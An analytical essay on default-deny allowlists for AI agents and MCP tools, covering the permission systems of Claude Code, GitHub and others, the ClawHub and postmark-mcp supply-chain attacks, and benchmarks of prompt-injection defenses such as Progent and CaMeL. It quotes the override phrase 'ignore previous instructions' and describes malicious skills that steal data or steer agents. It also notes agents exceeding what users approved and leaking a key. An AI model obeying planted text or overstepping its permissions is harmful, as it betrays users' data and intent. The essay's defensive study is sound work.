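# The hidden costs of default-deny rules in AI agent and tool ecosystems

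## What is a default-deny rule, and where do AI agents meet one?

A default-deny rule is a security rule that blocks everything except the items on an approved list, called an allowlist. A default-allow rule admits everything except the items on a blocklist. An office network that opens only twenty named websites follows default-deny, while a mail filter that blocks known spammers and delivers all other mail follows default-allow. The two can give the same results for items that somebody has already examined, but they differ on unexamined items, which include most new ones.

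The list-keeper is the user, employer, platform or website that decides what goes on the allowlist. Many systems also give the list-keeper a third setting, "ask", which leaves undecided cases to a person. The program stops and shows a permission request, a message that describes the action and asks the user to approve or refuse it. This is still close to default-deny, since nothing unlisted goes through until someone approves it. The protection it gives depends on how carefully that person checks the request.

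The default-deny principle appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight design principles for computers shared by many people. They called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They had two main reasons. First, designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things in it, and it is safer if those stay closed. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out somebody who should have access, and people detect that quickly (presumably because the person complains). If the mechanism works by excluding people instead, a mistake tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

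Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also includes something like "ask" in the term "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the need is real. They offered their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and another of the eight was that protection should be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly.

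### Agents, tools and planted instructions

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands or using websites, to finish a task. Besides explaining how to find a repair service, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the repairer's website, pick a time and fill in the form. It acts by calling tools, which are functions for jobs like reading mail or making a payment.

Many developers supply tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The agent's software fetches the server's list of tools, each described in ordinary language. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the software sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model as more text. A repair firm can therefore build one booking server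 that works with any agent that supports the standard.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, developers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution and distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. The agent's software must also get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, so the standard's default is, in effect, "ask". The protocol can't enforce this, according to the specification itself, so whoever builds the software decides whether to follow it.

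The particular danger with agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a page, file or tool result to make an agent act against its user's wishes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a web page containing "ignore previous instructions", followed by a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. A person would recognize the trick, but a model takes in the user's request and the attacker's sentence as the same kind of text, and may follow the wrong one. Default-deny is a blunt defence that keeps the agent off the page. It can also limit the damage when nobody is attacking. Anthropic also worries about agents that misjudge how much a command will affect, or that go further than the user would have approved to finish the job.

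### One booking, four lists

Suppose the printer in a small office breaks, and a developer there asks an agent to book a repair. The nearest repair firm is honest and good at the work. It launched its website last month and its booking tool, an MCP server, last week. The firm is a newcomer, meaning it has no record that a list-keeper can check. Up to four lists could block the booking.

**The user's own rules.** Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can also read web pages and call MCP servers. Its user can write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets an action run without a permission request, an ask rule forces a request, and a deny rule blocks the action. A rule can cover a kind of command, a website, a whole MCP server or a single tool on it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies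 the first match even if a later rule is narrower. If the developer has denied all MCP tools, adding a rule that allows the repair firm's server has no effect. Denying is also easier than allowing, because one line can deny every MCP server, but the user has to name each server to allow it.

A developer's rules are unlikely to mention a firm that the developer has never heard of. When no rule applies, Claude Code's response depends on which of its several permission modes is in use. In Manual mode, it asks the developer, who can say yes once, say no, or in many cases choose "Yes, and don't ask again". For a website, that last choice saves an allow rule for later sessions, so an allowlist can grow without anyone deliberately writing one. In "don't ask" mode, which Anthropic intends for automated pipelines and restricted environments, Claude Code refuses anything it would otherwise have asked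 about.

Interactive sessions now normally start in a third mode, auto, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Reading the repair firm's website would probably pass, since the defaults allow read-only web requests. Sending the office's address and telephone number to the booking tool is less likely to pass, because Anthropic's block rules cover sending data to a service the user never specified, and the developer asked for a repair without naming a firm.

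"Ask" also needs somebody to answer, so for an agent working alone it can have the same effect as "deny". When a script runs Claude Code in Manual mode with no person present, calls that need approval fail unless the developer has approved them in advance or set up another way to approve them.

**The employer's policy.** The office may use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can call MCP servers. An administrator keeps the list here, and can give Copilot the address of a registry (a catalogue of MCP servers) and choose between two policies. Under "Allow all", the default in GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025), developers can use any server and the catalogue is only a set of recommendations. Under "Registry only", Copilot blocks every server outside the catalogue. This applies to servers on the developer's own machine as well as remote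 ones, and a local server's identifier must match its catalogue entry exactly, according to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*. If two policies apply to the same person, an enterprise's policy overrides that of an organisation inside it, and "Registry only" takes precedence over "Allow all".

GitHub no longer recommends this method, because it checks only names and identifiers, and a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file. In August, GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced a replacement, a central settings file that can identify a server by its web address or by the exact command that starts it. It blocks any configuration it cannot verify, and a server must pass every layer of policy that applies.

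Under either method, the booking tool fails unless an administrator has listed it. "Registry only" at least shows the developer "a clear policy message", according to GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025). The developer could then ask the administrator to add the server, but few people would do that for one printer.

Anthropic also keeps a public directory of connectors, its name for MCP servers that people can attach to its Claude models. Getting a server listed is fairly easy. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as "Community". It then reviews some of the most useful servers more closely and labels them "Verified", but says this is not a security audit.

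An unlisted server still works if the user types in its web address. But Anthropic makes only listed connectors discoverable inside Claude, and Claude may suggest one during a conversation when it suits the task. If the repair firm has not applied for a listing, Claude will never suggest its booking tool, even though nobody has rejected it. The rule is default-deny for suggestions and default-allow for use. For a firm whose customers have not heard of it, this may differ little in practice from being blocked.

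OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI reviews the apps in its registry and a user can add a server from outside it after ticking a box under a risk warning. On the Business plan, only administrators and owners may add such servers, so the employer's policy applies along with OpenAI's registry.

The last list applies at **the website itself**, where the agent is the one seeking admission. Many websites sit behind Cloudflare, a company that filters their traffic before it reaches them. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* describes a status the company gives to automated visitors that identify themselves in a way it can check and do not abuse their access. Cloudflare also sorts these visitors by behaviour, with one category for agents that visit a page on a person's behalf and another for those that check out or complete other transactions.

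Cloudflare therefore decides which agents are Verified, and the website's owner decides what to block or allow. What happens to an unverified agent depends on the site's rule for unidentified automated traffic. If the developer's agent comes from a small company that Cloudflare has not verified, and whoever built the repair firm's website chose a strict setting, the firm turns away its own customer. Even when an agent is Verified, many different people can direct it, and Cloudflare points out that a site may trust the company that runs the agent without trusting all of those people.

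### Two errors, one of them hard to see

If any of these lists stops the honest repair firm's booking, that is a false block, the refusal of something harmless. The firm could instead be a front, with hidden text on its booking page telling the agent to send over the office's customer files. Letting the agent reach that page would be a false admission, the acceptance of something harmful. A default-deny rule reduces false admissions but causes more false blocks. Avoiding both errors is difficult because the two firms look alike to the list-keeper on the first day, each with a new website, a new tool and no history.

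Weighing the two errors against each other requires counting both. Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrongful refusals to be the easy ones to spot, which was reasonable in their setting because the person refused was an authorised user of a shared machine who knew what he had asked for and could find whoever ran the system. An agent's refusals often fall on an outsider. The developer may see a permission request or a policy message, but the repair firm sees neither. In the directory there is no refusal to see, and the same is true of some of the user's own rules. When a deny rule in Claude Code names a whole tool, the software removes that tool from the model's view, so the agent never tries to use it and there is no attempt to log.

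Agents also carry on after a refusal. Anthropic designed auto mode so that a blocked agent looks for a safer route, and reports that it usually finds one. This is sensible, since a single mistaken block would otherwise end a long task. In the printer case, though, the other route is probably a larger firm whose booking tool is already on the list. The developer is satisfied because the printer gets fixed, but the new firm loses business without learning why.

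Some records of refusals do exist. Claude Code lists actions that its automated reviewer has blocked under a "Recently blocked" tab, where the user can approve them, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Somebody still has to work out whether each refusal was a mistake. Anthropic's internal incident log covers harm done by agents, such as deleted branches of code, an engineer's access token uploaded to a shared computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. The company had to run a separate test to find out how often its reviewer stopped harmless actions. That test used 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work and put the rate at 0.4%. Even a test like that covers only what agents tried to do, so it cannot count the tools they never saw.

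An approved tool can also stop working. ChatGPT uses a frozen copy of the tool list that a company's administrator approved. If the server's developer later makes an incompatible change, calls can fail until an administrator reviews the new version, and OpenAI does not alert the administrator when a review is due.

Saltzer and Schroeder are still right in some cases. A developer who needs one particular server and gets a policy message instead will complain the same afternoon. Their argument is weaker where a substitute is easy to find, or where whoever loses out is outside the list-keeper's organisation, and both tend to be true of bookings and purchases. In those cases, a list-keeper who relies on complaints and incident reports will hear about most of the damage from admitting too much but little of the damage from refusing too much, and will probably make the list stricter than the two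 kinds of damage together would justify.

Default-deny has three main drawbacks. Honest newcomers like the repair firm lose customers to competitors already on the list. Users who get repeated permission requests start approving them without reading them. And people and companies whose work is blocked by the list find ways around it, sometimes using arrangements that nobody checks.

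## What does default-deny prevent, and how many tasks does it cost?

There is a strong case for accepting these drawbacks, and Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) makes it most bluntly. Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, put default-allow first on his list, calling it "Default Permit". He recalled that early network managers blocked three services they knew to be risky and let everything else through. Whenever somebody found a hole in another service, the managers had to decide whether to block that too, and hope they did so before an attacker got in.

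The second dumb idea on Ranum's list was the blocklist, or "Enumerating Badness". An antivirus package of the time could identify more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. A list of those programs takes much less work to maintain, and a machine that runs nothing else will also block viruses that haven't been written yet.

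Ranum tried default-deny on an online banking site. At his suggestion, the client listed every correctly formed web address on the site and diverted all other requests to a locked-down server that held only images and error pages. Ranum reports that the site held up well. This is only one anecdote, and a website is a favourable case for default-deny because whoever builds it can know every address on it.

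When Ranum made this argument to executives, they typically objected that a company network is too complicated for anyone to list what it needs. He replied that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the network is doing can't plan for growth or disasters either. That is a fair answer for an office whose programs change a few times a year, but it assumes that somebody can find out in advance what people will need.

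For AI agents, the first half of Ranum's argument holds up well. A planted instruction is ordinary language, which an attacker can reword endlessly, so no list of forbidden sentences will ever be complete. The second half is weaker because, although an agent may have only a few dozen tools, whether it needs a particular one depends on the task. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that sends email. The agent needs it when the user says "email Alice an update", but if the user only wants a summary of unread messages, the same tool gives an attacker a way to get private data out. They argue that a rule loose enough for every task won't stop attacks, and that tightening it to fit one task makes it too strict for the others.

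Harm can also come from two permitted actions in a row, with no attacker involved. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to start a project by copying a settings file from another project, and then asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The settings file contains a private key, so the agent publishes the key. They saw Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, do exactly this. The user had asked for both steps, and any sensible allowlist would include both tools. A fixed rule could prevent the leak only by something drastic like cutting off network access, and Adam and colleagues expect that users would soon switch such a rule off. (That is a prediction, though a believable one.)

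An agent's allowlist can still be short, as Ranum wanted, but someone has to write a new one for each task. The more ambitious defences use a model to write it.

### What got into the open markets

Two recent cases show what happens when nobody keeps an allowlist. The larger involved ClawHub, a market for skills used by an AI agent called OpenClaw. Skills are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that give the agent a new ability. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

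At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Oren Yomtov, a Koi researcher, did the audit with his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total, and 335 of these seemed to come from a single campaign. The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools such as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters, and gave 29 of them names that were misspellings or variants of "clawhub".

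Most of them had professional-looking documentation that told the user to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to other computers. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a later collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found a fake prerequisite of this kind in 86.3% of them. A few skills in Koi's audit were subtler. Two prediction-market tools contained working code with one hidden line that gave the attacker control of the machine when the tool was used as advertised.

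Counts of malicious skills differ between teams. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 on ClawHub, which had grown past 10,700 skills, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites another team that had traced at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February, with 677 from one account. Presumably the teams used different tests, and the market was changing daily. ClawHub seems to have had an unusually high share of malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed only 157 as malicious, about 0.16%. That survey counted a skill only if its behaviour confirmed the suspicion, which may explain part of the gap.

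A rule that refused every publisher without a checkable record would probably have stopped the ClawHub campaign immediately. The record would have had to be one the attackers couldn't fake, because they had inflated their download counts and ratings until their skills ranked above honest ones. But the rule would also have refused a lot of honest work. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that nobody could have told the campaign's twelve accounts from honest new publishers in advance. For each malicious skill, blocking everything on ClawHub would have stopped about seven apparently harmless ones by Koi's first count, or more than 600 at the rate in the wider survey.

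ClawHub kept its market open and added automatic scanners that block skills they recognise as malicious. This is still what Ranum calls enumerating badness. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied the market from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that people could still download. One contained 22 megabytes of filler, enough to exceed many scanners' size limits. Another security firm had publicly exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Two others reused the fake prerequisite from February with a new server, and ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one of them.

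The remaining two are harder for any scanner to detect, because the harm came from what they told the agent to do. One presented itself as a financial adviser and had the agent recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the products at any time after installation. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a new token.

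Five skills is a small number for a market of that size, and nobody can calculate the scanners' catch rate without knowing how many they stopped. Koi and Palo Alto Networks also sell protection against such skills. Still, the skills were real, and OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts involved.

The second case is smaller but more awkward for default-deny. In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, and most of its code was copied from Postmark's own. According to Koi, the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour, and the developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted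 him, but that didn't remove the copies people had already installed.

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643 and dated the first upload to 15 September. Koi also warned about tools that work safely for months before becoming malicious, but if that date is right, this tool had been available for two weeks at most.

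If an employer had approved the package by name at version 1.0.10, its allowlist would also have let in the malicious version 1.0.16. ChatGPT's frozen copy of an approved tool list probably wouldn't have helped either, since a tool can start copying emails without any change to its name or description. The developer wasn't an obvious newcomer. He used his real name, had legitimate projects on GitHub and maintained 31 other packages.

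Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm, so a list-keeper who accepted Postmark tools only from Postmark would have refused this one from its first version. Default-deny helps here if each approval covers the tool's publisher and version. An allowlist that checks only names gives much less protection than it seems to.

### Measuring protection and lost work together

Researchers can't learn from incidents how much useful work a strict rule would have blocked, so they run agents through simulated tasks with and without a defence. Many use the test introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

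AgentDojo simulates four settings with 74 tools in total: an office with email and calendars, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each of the 97 user tasks is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill described in a file. The attacker's goals include getting the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with goals gives 629 cases. Each case plants the attacker's instructions where the agent is likely to read them during the task, such as inside the bill. Afterwards, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker received any money. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a second model to judge the results because the planted text might manipulate that model too.

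Researchers measure utility, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, both with and without an attack. They also measure the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that refused every task would score zero on both, so neither score means much without the other.

The simplest default-deny design in the original paper is the tool filter. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model picks the tools it will need for the task, and the software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise some emails might keep the tool for reading mail and lose the one for sending it.

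The results were encouraging but are now dated, as they come from 2024 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks when nobody attacked and 50% under attack. Attacks succeeded in 57.7% of cases in one set of runs and 47.7% in another. The tool filter cut attack success to 7.5% and raised task completion under attack to 56.3%, because it blocked attacks that had often derailed the agent.

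*PromptArmor* (2025) later tested the tool filter as a baseline on AgentDojo and measured an attack success rate of 0.79%. But the agent completed only 18.8% of its tasks under attack, whereas in the earlier experiment the filter had barely reduced task completion. A task fails if the model leaves one necessary tool off its list, so the result probably depends heavily on which model chooses the tools.

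Debenedetti and colleagues explain that the filter did well in their test because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. The filter fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance because one result determines what it must do next. It also fails when the tools needed for the task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases. For example, an agent that has to make a payment needs the payment tool, which an attacker can also use.

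Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues, deals with both problems with rules that cover a tool call's arguments as well as the tool. A rule might allow Slack messages to Alice and nobody else. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. Somebody has to approve this because it gives the agent more power. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts the Slack rule to that one recipient, and this change takes effect automatically. Then the agent reads a message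 with a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the call fails. If the planted text leads the model to propose such a rule, somebody has to approve that too, because it would also give the agent more power.

Progent tests for "more power" mathematically. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that rules P allow. Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. A logic program makes this comparison without reading the emails, so clever wording in them has no effect on the result.

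With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when the approver accepted every request for more permissions, as a careless user might. A careful human reviewer reduced it to zero, and only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. When Shi and colleagues froze the first set of rules for the whole task, attack success was still only 2.5%, but the agent completed somewhat fewer tasks than when the rules could expand. They report that Progent kept utility roughly level across the models they tried, with a slight loss for some.

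Wizwand's *Secure LLM Agent Task Completion on AgentDojo*, a page that collects published scores, lists Progent with GPT-4o at 76.3% utility without an attack and 61.2% under attack, with an attack success rate of 2.2%. Both utility figures are higher than those for undefended GPT-4o in the original AgentDojo paper. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that Progent improves an agent's utility, but it makes a large loss of utility unlikely. With Progent, the smaller GPT-4o mini completed 54.7% of tasks without an attack, and 9.4% of attacks succeeded.

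Two choices by Shi and colleagues probably make these numbers look better. On AgentDojo they always allowed harmless read-only tools, so default-deny applied mainly to actions with consequences (a sensible user might set it up the same way). They also left out two attacks in which planted text persuades the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel. They considered these attacks unrealistic because someone who controls the hotel listing could simply change it. But the fake financial adviser on ClawHub did something fairly similar when it steered users towards products that paid its publisher, and rules about which tools an agent may call do little to stop bad advice.

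CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, is stricter. The model writes its whole plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted data, so planted text can't add a step. The plan is a small program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the software labels each piece of data with its origin and checks those labels before every tool call. These checks could stop the agent from sending a private file to an address from a stranger's web page, even if the plan included sending files.

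The most recent scores, from May 2026, cover only the Slack tasks. In the original AgentDojo test, attackers succeeded in 92% of these cases against undefended GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Agent Task Completion and Safety on AgentDojo Slack stock (test)* lists no successful attacks against CaMeL. Utility was 68.6% with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and 48.6% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is no undefended run of either model for comparison, so it is unclear how many tasks failed because of CaMeL. Shi and colleagues say that it does reduce utility, which makes sense because a fixed plan can handle "invite Dora, whose address is on her website" but will struggle with "do what Alice's email asks".

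### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests use the same planted text against every defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) has a model rewrite the text repeatedly until it gets past a particular defence. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack let through 28% of the rewritten attacks, and 64% on what *AutoDojo* calls "action-open" tasks, where the request presumably leaves the agent to find out what to do. That filter screens text for signs of an attack, so the result is mostly evidence against enumerating badness. Progent, which limits what the agent can do, held up against three kinds of adaptive attack in its developers' own tests.

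Utility under attack is also a slightly unfair measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that AgentDojo's attack text sometimes overwrites information that the task requires. If the attack replaces the contents of the bill, no agent can pay it, however good the defence. Utility without an attack is therefore a better guide to how many tasks a rule prevents an agent from completing, and it reflects most working days, when there is no attack.

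The trade-off also changes with better models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no defence, and Progent cut that to 0.5%. The gain was much smaller than with GPT-4o, for a similar amount of trouble. Even the CaMeL scores from May 2026 used models released in 2025, so the trade-off for the best current models is still a guess.

AgentDojo's biggest omission is new tools. Debenedetti and colleagues chose its tools by working out what the user tasks required, so every tool an agent needs is there from the start. If the office printer broke in AgentDojo, the repair firm's booking tool would already be in the set. A defence can lose points for blocking a useful tool, but the benchmark never tests it on a legitimate tool that nobody has approved yet. Progent's small losses therefore measure how well a model writes rules for familiar tools, but they don't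 measure how many tasks would fail if an agent needed a new one, such as the repair firm's.

Progent's results on a second test, ASB, suggest that case would be hard. Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of harmless tools for the same job. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which to trust. An experiment on newcomers would need to include both honest tools with no track record and malicious tools with similar descriptions, and count how many of each the defence blocked.

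## Why do honest newcomers pay, and what did email filtering show?

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to examine how honest newcomers suffer when they can't be told apart from cheats using new names. It considers auction sites, online games and patient support groups, where someone with a bad reputation could register again under another name. In the paper's model, a community where new names are free can't keep its members honest without treating newcomers badly. Email is a good case for comparing the model with practice, because anyone can set up a mail server and spammers can easily get new addresses.

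### A game with disposable names

A large group of people play a game in rounds, with new random pairs each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. Cheating therefore gains a player one extra point whatever the other does, but lowers the pair's total by one point. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so the average stay is 1/α rounds. Everyone can see what each name has done in the past, but not who is behind it.

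If players have to keep their names, they can all follow the rule of cooperating with everybody, including newcomers, except a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, when the next opponent cheats them in return. Players can therefore expect to lose points by cheating, unless they are likely to leave before the next round.

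This rule fails when names are free. A cheat can take the extra point, register under a new name and get the same friendly treatment as any other newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever if anybody cheats. That works in theory, but one accidental click would end all cooperation, and Friedman and Resnick suspect that somebody would end it for fun. A gentler version would punish newcomers only after a round in which somebody had cheated, but in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, newcomers would be punished after nearly every round.

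Making a new name unpleasant to have does work. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Newcomers must cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. After one round of this, the newcomer counts as established. A player who cheats has to start again under a new name, and the second round of dues cancels the gain. They mention a similar custom among people who traded cards for the game Magic online, where the trader without a reputation had to mail a card first and hope that the other one arrived.

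The dues need to be just large enough to offset the 1 point that a cheat gains. Suppose established players collect dues in a fraction q of rounds. A cheat is still in the game next round with probability 1 − α, now as a newcomer. In a dues round, meeting an established player costs the cheat 2 points. Meeting another newcomer costs 1, because an established player could have collected dues from that newcomer. Newcomers make up a fraction α of the players, so the expected cost of cheating is (1 − α) × q × (2 − α). Setting this equal to 1 gives

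q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

Each time a player collects dues, the group as a whole loses a point. The chance that a given player is an established one facing a newcomer is α(1 − α), so the average loss per player per round is α(1 − α)q, which simplifies to α/(2 − α). With full cooperation each player would earn 1 point a round, so α/(2 − α) is also the share of the possible total that the group loses.

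If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must collect dues in about 58% of rounds, and the group loses about 5% of what it could have earned. The loss is about 1% if a fiftieth of the players leave and 14% if a quarter do. Newcomers bear this loss in their first round. When a tenth of the players leave each round, a newcomer's first round is worth slightly less than zero points, instead of the 1 point it would be worth if they were welcomed. The average newcomer later recovers about half of this loss by collecting dues from others, but anyone who leaves after one round recovers nothing.

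Friedman and Resnick also proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better if the group is large and mistakes sometimes happen. Established players must earn sufficiently more than newcomers, or a good name isn't worth keeping. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to move points from newcomers to established players, because one group gains what the other loses. When a mail server rejects an honest message, the sender loses and nobody gains, so the formula probably understates the loss for email.

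Later papers call changing names to escape a bad reputation "whitewashing", and some support more lenient treatment of newcomers. According to *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013), Feldman and colleagues showed that a community should punish newcomers only if its turnover is high. In a model from *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011), members have a reputation between 0 and 3, and the community does best when newcomers start at 3. But starting newcomers at 3 also gives members the most to gain from dropping a damaged name, so it is safe only where getting a new name is expensive or difficult enough to deter this.

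### Charging for names, or issuing only one

An entry fee is the obvious way to make names cost something, but it hurts some people much more than others. Friedman and Resnick imagine poor players who feel each unit of the fee as a loss of 1 point, and rich players who feel it as a loss of 0.01. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to exceed 100 units to deter a rich player from cheating and coming back under a new name. A poor player would feel that fee as a loss of more than 100 points, when the whole stay in the game is worth only about 10. Similarly, a fee large enough for a professional spammer to notice could easily keep out a hobbyist.

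Their preferred solution is for an intermediary to issue each person only one identifier for a given community. Players cooperate with anyone who uses one of these identifiers, unless its holder has recently cheated, and they cheat everyone else. Holders can't escape a bad reputation by getting a second identifier, so other players can trust a newcomer who has one from the first round, and the loss from dues disappears.

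The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope and carbon paper. An applicant writes the new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant can show to other players as proof.

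This still requires a reliable way to tell real people apart, and people could cheat by borrowing friends' identities. Someone must also decide how large each community is. One name for all online auctions would make people more accountable than one name just for soft toy auctions, but it would also let others link activities a person wants to keep separate. Email doesn't limit people to one name, so a spammer can own as many domains as they can afford.

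### What a mail server asks of a stranger

Suppose the repair firm from the printer example runs its own mail server and sends a booking confirmation to a customer's Gmail account. In this game, the firm has two names, its domain and its server's IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), and both are new.

The receiving server may first look up the IP address on **a blocklist** of addresses that have sent spam. An address with no history should pass, but the firm may have rented one whose previous user sent spam, or one in a range that somebody has blocked entirely. Some providers also refuse whole types of address. GMX's *Requirements and Recommendations* require a permanent address, which excludes the changing ones that many home connections have. Outlook.com may refuse changing addresses too, according to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.

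Providers also keep a **reputation** for each address and domain, based partly on how often recipients report its messages as spam. The repair firm has no reputation yet. Google's *Email sender guidelines* advise senders to start with a small volume and increase it slowly. If Gmail starts delaying a sender's messages, Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* recommends stopping for 15 minutes, sending a single test message, and staying below the earlier volume for 24 hours. After that, senders commonly increase their volume by 25% to 100% a day. At those rates, going from 100 messages a day to 5,000 takes between six and 18 days. This process is quite like dues, since everybody goes through it and it ends.

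In Friedman and Resnick's game, each name's reputation depends only on its own behaviour, but a mail server can suffer for what its neighbours do. Google warns that everyone who sends from a shared IP address shares its reputation, and that when the address reaches its sending quota, all the domains that use it have to stop sending.

**Authentication** shows which domain a message really came from. It has three parts:

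- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM is a cryptographic signature that shows the domain's owner sent the message.
- DMARC checks that the domain that passed one of these tests is the one the reader sees in the "From" line, and it tells receiving servers what to do with messages that fail.

The repair firm can set up authentication with some technical work and no history, so the requirement is fairly easy for a newcomer to meet. Authentication also stops a spammer from pretending to be the repair firm. But a spammer can set up all three for a domain bought this morning, so a provider still has reason to be suspicious of new domains.

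With **greylisting**, the receiving server temporarily refuses the first message from an unfamiliar sender and IP address. BounceZero's *T-Online Deliverability Guide* describes a version in which the error code means "retry in 10 minutes", and properly built mail servers do this automatically. The method relies on spammers using cruder software that doesn't retry, so it fails against those who do. For a newcomer, the short delay hardly matters with a booking confirmation but is a nuisance with a login code.

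**Challenge-response** holds a message from an unknown sender, replies with a link or a simple question, and delivers the message once somebody responds. This is reasonable when a person is writing to an old friend, but the repair firm's booking software won't respond to the challenge, so the customer never gets the confirmation. And because spammers often forge the sender's address, many challenges go to people who didn't send the message.

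T-Online, the email service of Germany's Deutsche Telekom, seems to come closest to default-deny. According to a user in the forum thread *T-Online*, Telekom by default blocks addresses with no known reputation for sending mail, even if the server's authentication is set up correctly. To get unblocked, the operator has to publish a web page with a name and address and fill in a contact form.

In a 2022 mailing-list exchange, one administrator quoted a reply in which T-Online said it admits only "evidently commercial or similar operators" and told private users to send their mail through a hosting company or internet provider. Ludi (2022), in *how to deal with t-online's blocking*, answered that a request to admit an organisation's new server had worked. These are only a few users' accounts, but they are consistent with each other. The repair firm could probably get its server admitted if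 it knew to ask, but a hobbyist might be refused.

### The 2024 rules and the case for them

In October 2023, Neil Kumaran, a Gmail product manager, announced stricter rules for high-volume senders, with support from Yahoo. Since February 2024, every sender to a personal Gmail account has needed SPF or DKIM, valid records for its domain or IP address, and an encrypted connection. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages in a day needs SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and must make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a sender who reaches that threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

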